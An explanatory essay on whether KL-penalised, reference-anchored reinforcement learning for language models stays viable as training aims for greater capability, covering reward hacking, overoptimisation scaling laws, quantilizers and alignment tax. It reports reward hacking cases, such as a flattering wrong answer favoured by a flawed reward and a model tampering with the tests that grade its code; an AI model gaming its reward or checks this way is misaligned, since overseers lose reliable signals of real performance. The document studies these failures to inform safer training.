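# Whether conservative policy optimisation stays viable as capability gains require stronger optimisation

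## How training keeps a model close to a reference, and why

Conservative policy optimisation is reinforcement learning that limits how far a model may move from an earlier version of itself. Developers of language models use it because the scores they train against contain errors, and a model that moves far from the earlier version to raise its score tends to exploit those errors. They usually penalise the distance between the new model and the old one. Researchers disagree about whether this penalty stays useful once training aims for ability well beyond the old model's.

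### The parts of the setup

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the *policy*. Each round of training samples outputs from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the network to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Training starts from a model that already writes competent text, either a base model, which has only been pretrained, or a supervised fine-tuned model, which has also been trained on example answers. Conservative methods keep a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the starting one, as the *reference policy*.

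The scores come from either a reward model or a verifier. A *reward model* is a network that learns from human preferences how to score outputs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations of a text, and trained a network to give the chosen continuation the highest score. The network then replaced the labellers in scoring outputs over two million training episodes. A *verifier* is a program or rule that checks an output, for example by running unit tests on code or matching a final answer in mathematics.

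The score that training maximises, the *proxy reward*, differs from the *true reward*, which is what the designers want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) calls the signal in preference training "at best a proxy objective". *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true one. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) recounts a well-known case in which an agent in a boat-racing game circled endlessly to hit the same boost and never finished the race.

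Language models produce subtler cases. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, but the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the posts. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and the researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a shortcut. If so, the training had optimised for a standard that nobody intended.

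A reward model is most reliable on text similar to its training data, which often comes from the reference policy. As the policy drifts from the reference, the reward model has to score outputs unlike any it was trained on. This is the main argument for keeping the policy close. If the policy moves far enough away, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Later experiments have measured this effect, called *overoptimisation*.

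Staying close to the reference also protects abilities that the reward does not measure. The *alignment tax* is the performance developers give up to make a model safer or better aligned. Preference training, for example, made InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, worse on public language benchmarks. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, OpenAI mixed some ordinary pretraining back in to recover the lost performance.

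### The penalised objective and its solution

The standard method asks training to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where x is a prompt, y an output sampled from the policy π, r the proxy reward and π_ref the reference policy. The *KL divergence* measures how far the policy's distribution has moved. To compute it, take an output sampled from the policy, divide its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference, take the natural logarithm, and average over many outputs. The result is in units called nats, and zero means that the two distributions are identical. The quotient inside the logarithm, the *density ratio*, is how many times likelier the output has become.

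The coefficient β sets the minimum extra reward that justifies each additional nat of divergence from the reference. At β = 0.1, moving one more nat away must bring at least 0.1 of extra reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Under π*, each output's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. Rewriting the objective in terms of π* gives −β · KL(π ‖ π*) plus a constant. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π*.

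Suppose a user asks why a program crashes, and the model can give only a vague answer, a correct one, or a flattering but wrong one that the reward model scores highest. The multipliers exp(r/β) for these answers are 1, 2.7 and 20 when β = 1, and 1, 7.4 and 403 when β = 0.5.

| Answer | Reference policy | Proxy reward | True reward | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
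| Vague | 60% | 0 | 0 | 32% | 8% |
| Correct | 39% | 1 | 1 | 57% | 38% |
| Flattering and wrong | 1% | 3 | −1 | 11% | 54% |

The average proxy reward rises from 0.42 under the reference to 0.89 at β = 1 and 1.99 at β = 0.5, while the average true reward rises from 0.38 to 0.46 and then falls to −0.15. The looser penalty therefore scores better on the proxy, the only reward available during training, but leaves the user worse off than no training. The KL divergence from the reference is small in both cases, at 0.27 nats for β = 1 and 1.97 nats for β = 0.5. Because KL divergence is an average over outputs, it can stay small even when a rare output becomes much more likely. At β = 1, the bad answer is already eleven times as likely as under the reference.

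The penalty would be useful even if the reward were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that plain reward maximisation puts all probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie, so the model loses its variety and any usable measure of its own uncertainty. They interpret the penalised solution as applying Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, which they never asked labellers to judge.

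Because the formula multiplies each output's reference probability, an output that starts at zero stays at zero whatever its reward. An output with a very small reference probability becomes common only if its reward is very large or β is very small. Much of the later argument depends on how often the best answers are this unlikely under the reference.

### Budgets, early stopping and best-of-n

A *KL budget* replaces the penalty with a cap, so training maximises the reward while keeping the total KL divergence at or below Δ nats. For any given reward function, the two methods usually produce the same policy, since some value of β yields the policy that exactly uses up the budget. A fixed β and a fixed budget differ when the reward function is badly wrong. If the proxy reward of the flattering answer rises from 3 to 30, the policy at β = 1 gives that answer almost every time, because the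 divergence of 4.6 nats subtracts only 4.6 from a reward of 30. A budget of 0.27 nats would limit the same answer to about 15% of responses, however high its reward.

Early stopping is a rougher way to keep a model close to the reference. Developers track the KL divergence, or the quality of outputs on a separate test, and stop the run or return to an earlier checkpoint when either measure passes a set limit. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) combined a penalty with a limit of this kind. The researchers discarded every run that ended with a KL divergence above 20, because they found that larger values went together with repetitive reward hacking.

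*Best-of-n sampling* draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the network's weights. An output can be returned only if it is among the n draws, so it can become at most n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. In the toy example, best-of-10 returns the flattering answer 9.6% of the time.

Papers commonly give the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is an upper bound, although earlier work had presented it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most make the model always choose the better one, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula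 grows without limit as n increases. In the earlier example, the true figure for best-of-10 is 0.94 nats. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that the n draws almost never repeat, as is usual for long texts and moderate n.

Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n matched or beat penalised reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n also makes it easy to keep the divergence within a limit of Δ nats. The KL formula never exceeds log n, so drawing n = exp(Δ) samples cannot go over the limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) sets n this way to compare the two methods. But best-of-n is impractical for moving far from the reference, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion samples per prompt.

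### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* as an alternative to agents that maximise. It ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy reward, keeps the top-ranked outputs that together hold a fraction q of the reference's probability, and samples from those. With q = 1 it imitates the reference. As q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximiser, but it can still choose only outputs the reference might have produced.

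The outputs above the cut have a total reference probability of q, so dividing each one's probability by q makes the probabilities sum to one. An output above the cut therefore has probability π_ref(y)/q, an output below it has probability zero, and an output that straddles it has a probability in between. This guarantees that no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference.

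Now let c(y) be any harm that an output y might do, assuming only that it is never negative. The expected harm is the sum, over all outputs, of probability times c(y). No probability has grown by more than a factor of 1/q, so neither has the expected harm. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, choosing from the top 10% does at most ten times the expected harm of the reference, and choosing from the top 1% does at most a hundred times. Taylor also proved that no other strategy gets more expected reward under the same guarantee.

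This is attractive because nobody has to know what is wrong with the reward. The quantilizer uses only the ranking of outputs, so in the toy model at q = 0.1 it gives the bad, flattering answer 10% of the time whether that answer's score is 3 or 30. The KL-penalised policy lacks this protection because its density ratios depend on the size of the reward.

The guarantee depends on how safe the reference policy is, however. If the reference does something catastrophic once in a million outputs, a quantilizer at q = 0.01 may do so once in ten thousand. Repeated decisions increase the risk further. Ten successive decisions, each at q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times more likely than under the reference, and Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Carey found that the quantilizer gives the best worst-case performance when the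 proxy may overestimate an action's value by any amount but can underestimate it only to a limited degree. If there is no limit on underestimation, the guarantee disappears.

Carey also tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, each with a deliberately misleading reward. Full optimisation gamed the reward in all three, and the quantilizers did better. They clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations on one task, at q = 0.01, but did somewhat worse on the other two. These experiments are small, but they suggest that much of the benefit came from the demonstrations.

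### A fixed anchor and a moving one

A *trust region*, which people often confuse with the penalty towards a reference, limits how far one update may take the policy from its own recent version. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, compares each token's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the version that generated the sample, and stops rewarding further changes once the ratio leaves a narrow band. The limit is needed because samples from an old policy are a poor guide to improving a very different one.

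The trust region moves with the policy after each round, so many small permitted steps can take the policy any distance from where it started. A penalty towards a fixed reference instead grows with the total distance from the start. The two methods do different jobs, and Ziegler and colleagues used both at once. A *reference reset* falls between them. Developers replace the reference during training with a recent copy of the policy, and the penalty starts again from zero.

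The dispute is about the fixed reference. Lambert reports that regularisation is "coming back into vogue" for models that use tools, but is referring to limits on drift from the policy that produced the samples, not from the fixed reference.

### How β became a small constant

The idea is older than modern language models. Korbak and colleagues trace the name "conservative fine-tuning" to work by Jaques and others in 2017. When Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, they found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. So for some experiments they set a target KL divergence and used a controller that raised β when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it when below, changing it by at most 2% per step. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for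 positive sentiment, on continuations of about 24 tokens.

For summarisation, the same team fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, and fixing β later became common practice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports poor results at β = 0 and β = 2, and the best results at around 0.01 to 0.02. These values do not carry over between projects, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. According to Lambert, projects that still use a penalty now usually set β to a small constant, and many recipes for reasoning models have dropped the penalty.

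### The question in dispute

Can training that stays close to a reference remain viable when further gains in capability call for stronger optimisation?

One side argues that conservative policy optimisation will not stay viable, because a better policy has to move further from the reference, and a penalty on that movement reduces performance more as training aims for larger gains. On this view, conservative methods can bring out the best of what the reference model already does but cannot produce superhuman ability.

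The other side argues that no learned reward will ever be accurate enough to optimise hard, and that stronger optimisation only exposes more of the reward's errors. On this view, developers will have to accept some restraint, even if it noticeably reduces performance.

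## The case that staying close to a reference cannot reach superhuman performance

The penalised solution reweights the reference policy's outputs and adds no new ones. If the reference almost never solves a problem, a policy that stays near it will almost never solve it either. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, an early Alignment Forum post, illustrates this with Sudoku. An AI can solve the puzzle, but not the way a human would, so its learned imitation of a human filling in the grid usually fails. If the imitation gets one grid in a million right, a quantilizer choosing from its top 1% gets at most one in ten thousand right, although the AI could solve the puzzle if it were not tied to the imitation. When MIRI announced the quantilizer, it acknowledged that settling for good strategies reduces the benefits of smarter-than-human systems along with the risks.

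Critics of conservative methods generalise from this. Superhuman performance means succeeding where the reference rarely does, and the rarer the reference's success, the further the policy has to move from it. They argue that a limit loose enough to allow that movement also allows the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

### The least divergence that a success rate requires

Suppose the reference succeeds at a task with probability p, and developers want a policy that succeeds with probability s. The smallest KL divergence that can achieve this is

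s · log(s/p) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/(1 − p))

The policy that raises the success rate from the reference's p to s with the least divergence multiplies the reference probability of every successful output by s/p and of every failing output by (1 − s)/(1 − p). Favouring some successful outputs over others would increase the divergence without raising the success rate. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the KL-penalised solution has exactly this form, so no other training method can reach s with less divergence.

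If the reference succeeds one time in ten, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time must have a KL divergence from it of at least 0.9 · log 9 + 0.1 · log(1/9), or about 1.8 nats. If the reference succeeds one time in a million, the minimum is about 12.1 nats. Best-of-n sampling would need 22 draws to find a success 90% of the time in the first case and about 2.3 million in the second.

Graded rewards follow a similar pattern. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves that the gain in average reward can grow no faster than the square root of the KL divergence, provided that extreme rewards are about as rare under the reference as in a normal distribution. If rewards are exactly normal, raising the average by one standard deviation requires a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, raising it by three requires 4.5 nats, and raising it by six requires 18 nats.

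These figures are minimums, and real training probably uses more. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence for a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n came close to the limit, but PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) fell well short. GRPO, which is common in training reasoning models, scores each output against others sampled for the same prompt.

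### Capability and protection draw on the same budget

A KL budget limits how far the policy moves, whatever it moves towards. The reference might, for example, tamper with the tests that grade the model's code once in a billion times. The 1.8 nats that lift the easier task to 90% would also be enough to raise the rate of tampering to about 10%, and the 12.1 nats for the harder task would be enough to raise it to about 62%.

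The table gives these worst cases, with a cap on the density ratio, the quantilizer's kind of limit, for comparison.

| Reference success rate | KL needed for 90% success | Density ratio needed for 90% success | Once-in-a-billion output, worst case under that KL budget | Same output, worst case under that density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.8 nats | 9 | 10% | 9 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 900 | 31% | 9 in 10 million |
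| 1 in a million | 12.1 nats | 900,000 | 62% | 9 in 10,000 |

Tightening the budget doesn't help much. To guarantee that tampering stays below 1%, developers would have to limit the policy to about 0.15 nats. At that budget, the success rate could rise only to about 30% on the one-in-ten task and 1.7% on the one-in-a-million task. KL divergence hardly distinguishes a million-to-one output from a billion-to-one output, so it is hard to set a budget that allows a rare success but rules out a rare disaster.

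Capping the density ratio works much better in this example, because it limits each output separately. But it also fails when the disaster is as rare as the success, because a cap that lets the probability of a solution rise from one in a million to 90% allows the same rise for a disaster.

These are worst cases, and how close training gets to them depends on the reward. If tampering and an honest solution both score 1, the penalised policy keeps them in the same ratio as the reference. On the harder task, that ratio is a thousand honest solutions to each act of tampering, so tampering ends at about 0.09%. The danger comes from outputs that score higher than honest success, which are possible with a learned reward model but not with a pass-or-fail verifier.

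### What a fixed β does

A fixed penalty strength β applies to easy and hard prompts alike. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) derives the best policy for 0-or-1 rewards. For ordinary training, that policy multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β).

At a β of about 0.23, the multiplier is 81. If the reference completes a task one time in ten, this raises the odds of success from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1, or 90%. The one-in-a-million task rises to only about 81 in a million, which is below 0.01%. Reaching 90% on that task would add 0.9 of reward, but the penalty for the required 12.1 nats of divergence would be about 2.8, so the best penalised policy still almost always fails it.

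*SAGE* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limit. If only successful outputs earn any reward, and none earns more than R, the optimal policy under the penalty differs from the reference in the probability of any event by at most (exp(R/β) − 1) · p, where β is the strength of the penalty and p is the reference's probability of success. For the harder task, this limit is 80 in a million.

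Lifting the harder task to 90% requires a β of about 0.062, which also weakens the protection against a flawed reward. At β = 0.23 on the easier task, tampering would have to score about 4.2 points more than an honest solution to become equally common. On the harder task at β = 0.062, it would need only 0.43 points more. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a general version of this tension, in which the gap between training on a proxy reward and training on the true one grows as the reward error grows and as the penalty shrinks.

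A single β can be hard to set even for one task. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, trained a language model with a constant penalty and could not find a β that worked. Once the model discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised β enough to prevent this, the model never started to learn, so they switched to a KL budget.

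Another option is to let β vary between prompts. Matrenok and colleagues show that rewarding a model for at least one success in k attempts is equivalent to weakening the penalty on hard prompts and strengthening it on easy ones. With k = 8 and the same β of 0.23, their formula gives a success rate of about 14% per attempt on the one-in-a-million task, or a 71% chance of at least one success in eight. On the one-in-ten task, the success rate per attempt is 36% instead of 90%, though the chance of at least one success in eight is still 97%. This removes much of the objection to a fixed β, but because it works by weakening the penalty on the hardest prompts, it also weakens the protection there.

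### Why long tasks cost more

Cohen and colleagues note that when a model acts in steps, its KL divergence from the reference over a whole task is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. Small departures from the reference therefore add up.

Suppose a single error ruins a task, and the reference gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It then completes a 20-step task 12% of the time, and raising that success rate to 90% requires a KL divergence from the reference of at least 1.6 nats. At 100 steps, the reference succeeds about 27 times in a million, and reaching 90% requires at least 9.2 nats. At 1,000 steps, it requires at least 94.5 nats, and a fixed penalty coefficient β would have to be as low as 0.009.

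The required divergence grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, but under these assumptions p shrinks exponentially with the number of steps in a task, so the divergence grows in proportion to the task's length. Zeng and colleagues describe the same problem in mathematical search, where the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with depth and the successful ones become a vanishing fraction. The problem with long tasks is probably the critics' best point, since developers increasingly want models to work through such tasks on their own.

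### Two meanings of a growing tax

Critics often phrase this objection as a claim that the alignment tax grows with capability. The term is loose, and can mean either the reward that a restrained model forgoes or how far its developer falls behind competitors. Young (2026) notes in *What Is the Alignment Tax?* that people discuss the tax widely but had not formally characterised it.

The forgone reward grows as the gap between the reference and the task widens. At β = 0.23, the penalised policy falls 10 percentage points short of perfect success on the one-in-ten task and almost 100 points short on the one-in-a-million task. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, proposes treating the tax as a function of capability level, which suits a tax measured in forgone reward. The critics claim that this function slopes upwards, meaning that restraint forgoes more reward as capability increases.

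This calculation assumes that the reward is correct. If the reward is flawed, loosening the penalty can lower the true reward, as it did for the flattering answer in the earlier example, and in that case keeping the penalty tight does not sacrifice performance.

Competitive loss depends on what other developers do. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, calls a system performance-competitive to the extent that it does relevant tasks as well as its rivals, and worries that unaligned systems will outcompete aligned ones. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* measures the shortfall by the extra computation an aligned model needs to catch up. If the model must always generate two answers and keep the better one, this alignment tax is 100%. The post argues that even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market because customers can easily switch. On the one-in-a-million task,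 the policy at β = 0.23 would need about 28,000 attempts to match a rival that succeeds 90% of the time, and it would also need a reliable way to recognise a successful attempt.

If every developer kept the same penalty, none would be at a competitive disadvantage because of it, but the forgone reward would stay the same. A rule binding all developers could therefore solve the market problem without making any model more capable. Even a small shortfall that never grows could ruin one company if all its customers left.

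Some uses of AI can tolerate a large alignment tax. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests that a tenfold or even hundredfold cost might be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they are not competing for customers. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, specialised agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If those agents cost ten times as much and handle 1% of the work, the total cost rises by 9%. These proposals answer an objection about cost, but they help less if the restrained agent cannot do the dangerous task at all, which is what the critics expect for tasks far beyond the reference.

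### Who makes the argument

Developers who drop the penalty usually do so for performance. *CARE-RFT* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) says that, in practice, a strict penalty kept models too close to the base model for new reasoning behaviour to emerge on tasks with long chains of reasoning. Matrenok and colleagues likewise say that some recent methods leave the penalty out to allow larger shifts in the policy. Neither paper claims that removing it makes a model better aligned. In the *CARE-RFT* experiments, the model trained without the penalty gained 20 points over the base model on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 10 for the model trained with it, but became less factual and less well calibrated.

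Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. The penalty on an output grows without limit as its reference probability approaches zero, and they expect new reasoning strategies to lie among these improbable outputs. They propose a modified divergence that caps the penalty for making a token more likely. With its main parameter at 0.8, the divergence at any one token cannot exceed 0.22 nats. They intend the cap to help outputs that earn reward consistently, but an output that exploits a flaw in the reward may earn it consistently too.

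Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) object from the alignment side in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They accept that limiting how far a model moves from the reference can be useful, but say that these limits suppress valuable improvement and obscure the question of what the model should optimise. They leave out the explicit penalty and change the reward to allow for its possible errors.

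Cohen and colleagues defend conservative optimisation but concede part of this case. They write that regularising towards a trusted policy "limits the upside of RL", and they admit that their own proposal offers no route to the highest performance. They consider the lost performance worthwhile if it prevents a catastrophe.

### How much of the argument holds

Taken literally, the claim that a policy kept close to a reference cannot reach superhuman performance is false. Language models normally give every possible output some probability, however small, so a policy can reach any success rate below 100% with a finite divergence from the reference. For a single task, the required divergence also grows slowly as success under the reference becomes rarer. If success becomes a thousand times rarer, reaching a 90% success rate takes only about 6.2 more nats.

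The protection weakens much faster. Raising the success rate from p to s requires a density ratio of at least s/p, so the limit on how much likelier a harmful output can become must loosen in proportion to 1/p. If the reference succeeds a thousand times less often, the guarantee becomes a thousand times weaker. The critics' conclusion would be more accurate if it said that conservative training can reach very rare successes, but that its guarantee may by then be too weak to matter.

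The argument from long tasks also needs qualifying. In the 1,000-step example, a perfect policy makes each correct action only 1.11 times likelier than the reference does. It would be more reliable than any person without taking any action that is unusual for the reference. If developers capped the density ratio at 1.11 for each step, a disaster that takes a single action would remain almost as rare as before. The cap would do little to prevent a disaster that takes many ordinary steps, because the ratios multiply. It would also block any task that requires a step the reference almost never takes. The critics' case is therefore much stronger for superhuman insight than for superhuman reliability.

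Some of the failures that critics attribute to the penalty occur because training samples no successful outputs. If the reference succeeds once in a million attempts, a training run that samples a few thousand outputs per problem will usually produce no successes. Removing the penalty by setting β to zero does not help, because there is still no success to reinforce. Zeng and colleagues address this by giving the model guidance at intermediate steps.

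The calculation also holds the reference fixed. If better pretraining or new demonstrations raised the reference's success rate from one in a million to one in ten, the divergence needed to reach 90% would fall from 12.1 nats to 1.8. Resetting the reference to a more capable copy of the policy would have the same effect. But the guarantee is only relative to the current reference, so each new reference would need its own evidence of safety.

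## The case that reward models will never be accurate enough to optimise hard

Most of the critics' calculations assume the reward is correct. Defenders of restraint reply that enough training against a learned reward leads to overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where it begins.

### How the experiment worked

Measuring the true reward of many policies would take an enormous number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with the 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT and treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs by marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3-series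 policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by PPO.

As optimisation went on, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten samples, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of a hundred, its top-scoring answer was about a tornado. The proxy score was almost four times as high as for the sponge, but the gold score dropped from 0.48 to −0.34. Results on single questions are erratic, and with 30,000 samples the same proxy's top-scoring answer was a good one again (a pothole), but the average over many questions followed a smooth curve.

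### The two laws and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold reward, in standard deviations of the gold score, fits these formulas:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are coefficients that the researchers fitted to the results for each method and reward model. α sets how steeply the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly it then bends downwards. This β is not the strength of a KL penalty.

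The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot hold there, but the team kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse.

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), a KL divergence of α²/(4β²), with a gain of α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β · exp(α/β − 1). After the peak, the gain falls back to zero at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

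The table shows how the peaks move as the fitted β falls. The coefficients are invented for illustration, with α = 1 for both methods.

| Fitted β | Best-of-n: KL at peak | Best-of-n: peak gain | Reinforcement learning: KL at peak | Reinforcement learning: peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.6 nats | 0.63 | 20 nats | 1.8 |
| 0.35 | 2.0 nats | 0.71 | 41 nats | 2.2 |
| 0.30 | 2.8 nats | 0.83 | 106 nats | 3.1 |

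Cutting the fitted β by a quarter puts the best-of-n peak less than twice as far out, but puts the reinforcement learning peak more than five times as far out, because the formula for the latter has β inside an exponential. A somewhat better reward model can therefore allow much more training. The same sensitivity makes the peak hard to predict. A developer who believes that β is 0.30 when it is 0.40 would train to 106 nats, expecting a gain of 3.1. The actual gain would be about 0.7, less than half of what stopping at 20 nats would have given.

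### What moves the peak

For reinforcement learning, the fitted α hardly depended on the size of the reward model, while the fitted β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the reward model's parameter count grew. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with size. Larger reward models therefore tolerated more optimisation.

More preference data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

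Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the initial policy for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher gold score. These results count against the idea that a more capable model exploits a given reward model after diverging less from its initial policy. But the comparison covers only two policy sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that neither model could deliberately manipulate the reward model and expect that their scaling laws may break down for models that can.

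Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so a safe KL limit measured for one method is a poor guide to the other. The team trained without a KL penalty, except in the runs that tested one, because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

The main limitation is that the gold reward is another language model with a scoring head, from the same family as the proxies. It always labels the higher-scoring response in a pair as the better one, so the experiment leaves out human labelling errors, such as rewarding a response that merely looks good. All the models were also from the GPT-3 generation, and the main results come from one set of prompts.

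### Retraining the reward model

Developers can collect new preferences on the current policy's outputs, retrain the reward model, and carry on. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k cover a total distance d. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

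R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining over k rounds adds βd log k to the gain from a single round over the same distance. It does not change the α term, so it does not recover the gain lost to ordinary noise in the reward. Under the formula, the gain peaks k times further out in d, which is k² times further in KL divergence, and the peak is k times as high. In the first row of the table, four rounds would move the peak from 20 nats to 321 and raise the gain from 1.8 to 7.2. The researchers expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

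Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Retraining the proxies clearly helped. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergence. However, most variants improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

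The most reliable variant restarted the policy from the supervised fine-tuned model each round and trained the reward model on all the data so far. Policies continued from the previous round, as the formula assumes, had already overoptimised and did not recover. Their average gold reward never rose above zero in rounds three and four. The formula also assumes many short rounds, and these were long enough to overshoot the peak, so they don't test it cleanly. The results still suggest that retraining works much better before a policy has overoptimised than after.

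### Measurements with newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add what the original laws lacked, a rule for how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, and p the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K term reproduces the early rise that Gao and colleagues found, in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The M term is a ceiling that no amount of further optimisation can lift.

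They tested the ceiling with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew roughly as √(log M), which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) and log M fitted about equally well.

Either way, the gain grows very slowly with more data. If it is proportional to √(log M), going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises it by about 9%, and doubling it would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons. The researchers conclude that the KL budget should grow with log M, which means about 2.3 more nats for every tenfold increase in data. By this rule, a task whose solutions are a thousand times rarer, and which therefore needs 6.2 extra nats, would require about 500 times as many comparisons.

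The proof treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise, which should make the bound too pessimistic. The slow growth in the experiments is harder to dismiss, because those networks could generalise. However, Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted samples from the reference. They did not train a policy by reinforcement learning or use human preferences.

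Experiments that train current policies show the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from grading answers against written criteria. During training on medical questions, the gold score on a separate health benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

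Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied reward models that judge pairs of stories by generating text. A 32-billion-parameter evaluator trained on Reddit votes supplied the gold ratings. One 4-billion-parameter judge trained to reason before deciding agreed with this evaluator 83.2% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the same model without that training. The policy that learned from the trained judge reached a gold rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy that learned from the untrained judge was at 542.

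Judges that answered without reasoning were less accurate on the fixed test set than judges that reasoned first, yet they produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well. The newer result suggests that accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicts how well a reward model holds up in training. Larger judges did help, even when larger than the policy. The advantage of answering directly may not be general, because the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained and a limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

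### Why optimisation finds the errors

A reward model is least reliable on outputs unlike those of the reference policy, and optimisation favours high-scoring outputs wherever they occur. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so selecting for high scores selects for both quality and overrating.

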